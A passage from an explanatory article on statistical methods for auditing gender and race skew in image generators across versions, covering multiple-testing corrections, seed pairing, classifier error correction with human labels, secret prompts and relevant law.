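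The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gupta and Brown used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results from lowest p-value to highest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The auditor compares the p-value at rank k among m tests with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m, finds the last result below its threshold, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%.

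In this invented audit of 20 prompts, the other 15 p-values are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five changes. Benjamini–Hochberg would leave three, and the stricter Bonferroni correction would leave one. A practical compromise is to select prompts with Benjamini–Hochberg and retest them with new images, since a false alarm seldom repeats.

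Gupta and Brown corrected for the ten tests in their paper, but not for all the changes in individual occupations that they discuss. Pilots, for example, were 98% men in 3 Medium and 80 to 88% men in earlier versions. Compared with 88%, the change has a p-value of about 0.005, which would miss the Bonferroni threshold for 20 occupations, though compared with 80% it would pass easily. The change is probably real, but if an auditor found it by searching 20 occupations, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

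Stricter thresholds require more pictures. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes 385 pictures per prompt from each version without a Bonferroni correction, and about 730 with the correction for 20 prompts.

### Why the same seed does not give the same person

A seed is a number that fixes the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. One model normally produces the same picture each time it is given the same prompt and seed, but this does not guarantee that two versions given the same seed will produce a matched pair, like photographs of one patient before and after a treatment. Pairing photographs by patient can make a comparison more precise because it removes differences between patients.

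Using the same seed in two different architectures doesn't produce matching pictures, because each network has learned its own way of turning noise into a picture. One seed might lead to an old man in version 1.5 and a young woman in XL. At native settings the noise differs too, because a 1024-pixel picture starts from a grid with four times as many cells as a 512-pixel one.

With n seeds, the variance of the difference between two versions' shares is

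[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2c] / n

where c is the covariance between the labels that the two versions' pictures get for the same seed. If seeds have no common effect, c is zero and pairing gains nothing. Auditors can estimate c from their own pictures before deciding. The likeliest exceptions are close relatives such as 1.4 and 1.5, which developers trained from the same earlier model. Prompts, by contrast, do form pairs, since "a nurse" asks both versions for the same thing.

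Reusing seeds across phrasings can reduce precision. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for every version and occupation, so the 100 pictures of each occupation, in five phrasings, started from only 20 noise patterns. If the same noise tends to produce similar people for "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", the 100 pictures carry less information than 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25 between pictures that share a seed, they would carry only as much as 50 independent pictures. Using new seeds for each phrasing avoids this problem.

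### When the labelling errors change

Generating more pictures reduces sampling error but not labelling error. Suppose half of the people are women in both versions, and a classifier labels every man correctly. It mislabels 10% of the women in the old version and 30% of those in the new one, perhaps because the new pictures have a different style. The apparent share of men is then

old version: 50% + 10% × 50% = 55%

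new version: 50% + 30% × 50% = 65%

The audit would show a rise of 10 points when nothing had changed, and a larger sample would make the wrong result look more certain. The error can also reverse the direction of a change. If women's share had actually risen from 50% to 55%, the audit would still show men's share rising, from 55% to 61.5%.

Even an accurate classifier can make errors large enough to affect a comparison. Teo and colleagues had people label thousands of generated faces, then compared each group's share with the share measured by software. A classifier with about 97% accuracy still misstated one group's share by 5% of its true value, and CLIP misstated a share in Stable Diffusion's output by up to 9%. These errors are larger than the 0.32 to 2.35% by which earlier researchers had reported that new methods improved fairness.

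A classifier's accuracy also depends on the images it is tested on. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 1,832 generated faces, whose labels were known because everyone in each group had the same requested race and gender. DeepFace identified gender correctly in 93% of them, while FairFace and CLIP exceeded 99%. In an earlier test on different generated images, DeepFace was correct only 81.3% of the time. An auditor therefore can't apply an accuracy figure from one study to another model version.

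Kolli and colleagues tested one labelling system on several generators. It was right 92.1% of the time for XL, 90.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 86.4% for FLUX.1. These figures cover many traits besides gender and race. The researchers scored the labels against the prompts, so if FLUX.1 ignored a requested trait, they counted that as a labelling error.

Fadahunsi and colleagues checked their software separately for each version, but 89 pictures per version and prompt style are too few to show whether the software's accuracy differed between versions. For prompts about "a person", it identified ethnicity correctly in 97% of the pictures from version 2.1 and 91% of those from XL. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to +13 percentage points.

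### Correcting with human labels

To correct for labelling errors, auditors can have people label a random sample of each version's pictures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a 1978 formula for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. They apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, but it works equally well for a gender classifier:

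corrected share of men = (m + w − 1) / (v + w − 1)

Here m is the share of pictures the classifier labels as men, v is the share of pictures of men it labels correctly, and w is the same share for pictures of women. In the example, v is 1 for both versions, and w is 0.9 for the old version and 0.7 for the new one.

old version: (0.55 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.9 = 0.50

new version: (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.50

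The correction removes the false increase, but it needs human labels from both versions. Applying the old version's error rates to the new one gives (0.65 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.9, or 61%, which makes the false increase slightly larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when comparing two language models on biology questions. With shared error rates, the correction ranked the better model below the other with high confidence.

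Fiedler recommends reporting v + w − 1 for each model. This value is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A low value makes the correction unstable. If the value differs clearly between two versions, those versions can't share error rates.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates come from a limited sample. Chen and colleagues analyse an alternative called prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the classifier to refine them:

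estimate = h + λ × (C − c)

where h is the share of men in the hand-labelled sample, c is the classifier's figure for the same sample, C is its figure for a much larger sample, and λ sets how much weight the classifier gets. If C is higher than c, the hand-labelled sample probably contains too few men by chance, and the formula raises the estimate.

The table compares the methods for the same example, with 200 hand-labelled pictures and 2,000 machine-labelled ones per version. The true change is zero.

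| Method | Estimated change in men's share, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Classifier without correction | +10.0 ± 3.0 points |
| Classifier, corrected with the old version's error rates | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Classifier, corrected with each version's own error rates | 0 ± 8.2 |
| Human labels only | 0 ± 9.8 |
| Human labels refined by the classifier | 0 ± 6.1 |

The two wrong answers have the smallest margins. Human labels refined by the classifier give the best result here, but only if the hand-labelled pictures are a random sample of the full set. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can become biased when the hand-labelled pictures differ from the rest, while the 1978 formula does not as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same.

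All of this assumes that the human labels are right. In *EquiSteer* (2026), a study of a bias correction, two people independently labelled 600 pictures without knowing which ones had the correction or how the classifier had labelled them. Auditors can hide the version from labellers in the same way, although differences in picture quality may still reveal it. Race needs more care than gender, because there are 30 ways to mistake one of six groups for another, but only two ways with two groups. A small sample may also contain hardly any faces from the rarer groups.

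### Cost, known prompts and old categories

Such an audit needs many pictures, but labelling them by hand is feasible. Testing 20 occupations with 385 pictures per occupation from each version takes 15,400 pictures for two versions, and more if the audit allows for multiple comparisons. At five seconds a picture, one person could label 15,400 pictures by gender in about 21 hours. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled almost as many by hand and had to replace only 68 because they showed no person or both a man and a woman.

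According to Chen and colleagues, the classifier can reduce the number of human labels needed by roughly the share of the variation it explains. With the error rates in the example above, detecting a change from 50% to 60% would take about 115 hand-labelled pictures per version instead of 385, if the classifier labels many thousands more. Auditors can also reuse the old version's labelled pictures in the next comparison, so each later release needs about half as many new hand labels as the first test.

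A more serious problem is that developers can tune a model to prompts they know. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested face software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on pictures of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender, but none had covered Clarifai. The gap in gender accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. But on age, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points.

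Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what audits measure. The age results are not conclusive, because age is harder to estimate and Clarifai's age gap was smaller, at 11.2 points. Still, an image developer could easily balance the images generated for "a photo of a doctor" without changing those for "a doctor talking to a patient".

Auditors can guard against this by keeping some prompts secret. If the skew falls by 20 points on the published prompts and by 2 on the secret ones, the developer has probably tuned the model to the test. The face companies had no access to the *Gender Shades* photographs before the retest, which makes their improvement more convincing. A company that runs the model on its own servers can log every prompt, so auditors need to replace some of the secret ones after each test.

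Categories can also become outdated. Raji and colleagues point out that audits by gender and skin tone miss other groups, and cite face software that locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. But changing the categories changes the scores. If three groups have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the MAD is 0.11. Merging the two smaller groups gives two equal halves and a MAD of 0 for the same pictures. Auditors who keep the pictures can relabel both versions' pictures under the new categories and also publish the results under the old ones.

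### Legal duties

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations for high-impact generative models. A law mandating evaluations would require the kind of audit described here only if it also covered the demographics of the people in the pictures and required testing again when a new version is released.

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with bias audits directly. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. Neither example requires anyone to retest the demographics of an image generator's output after each release.
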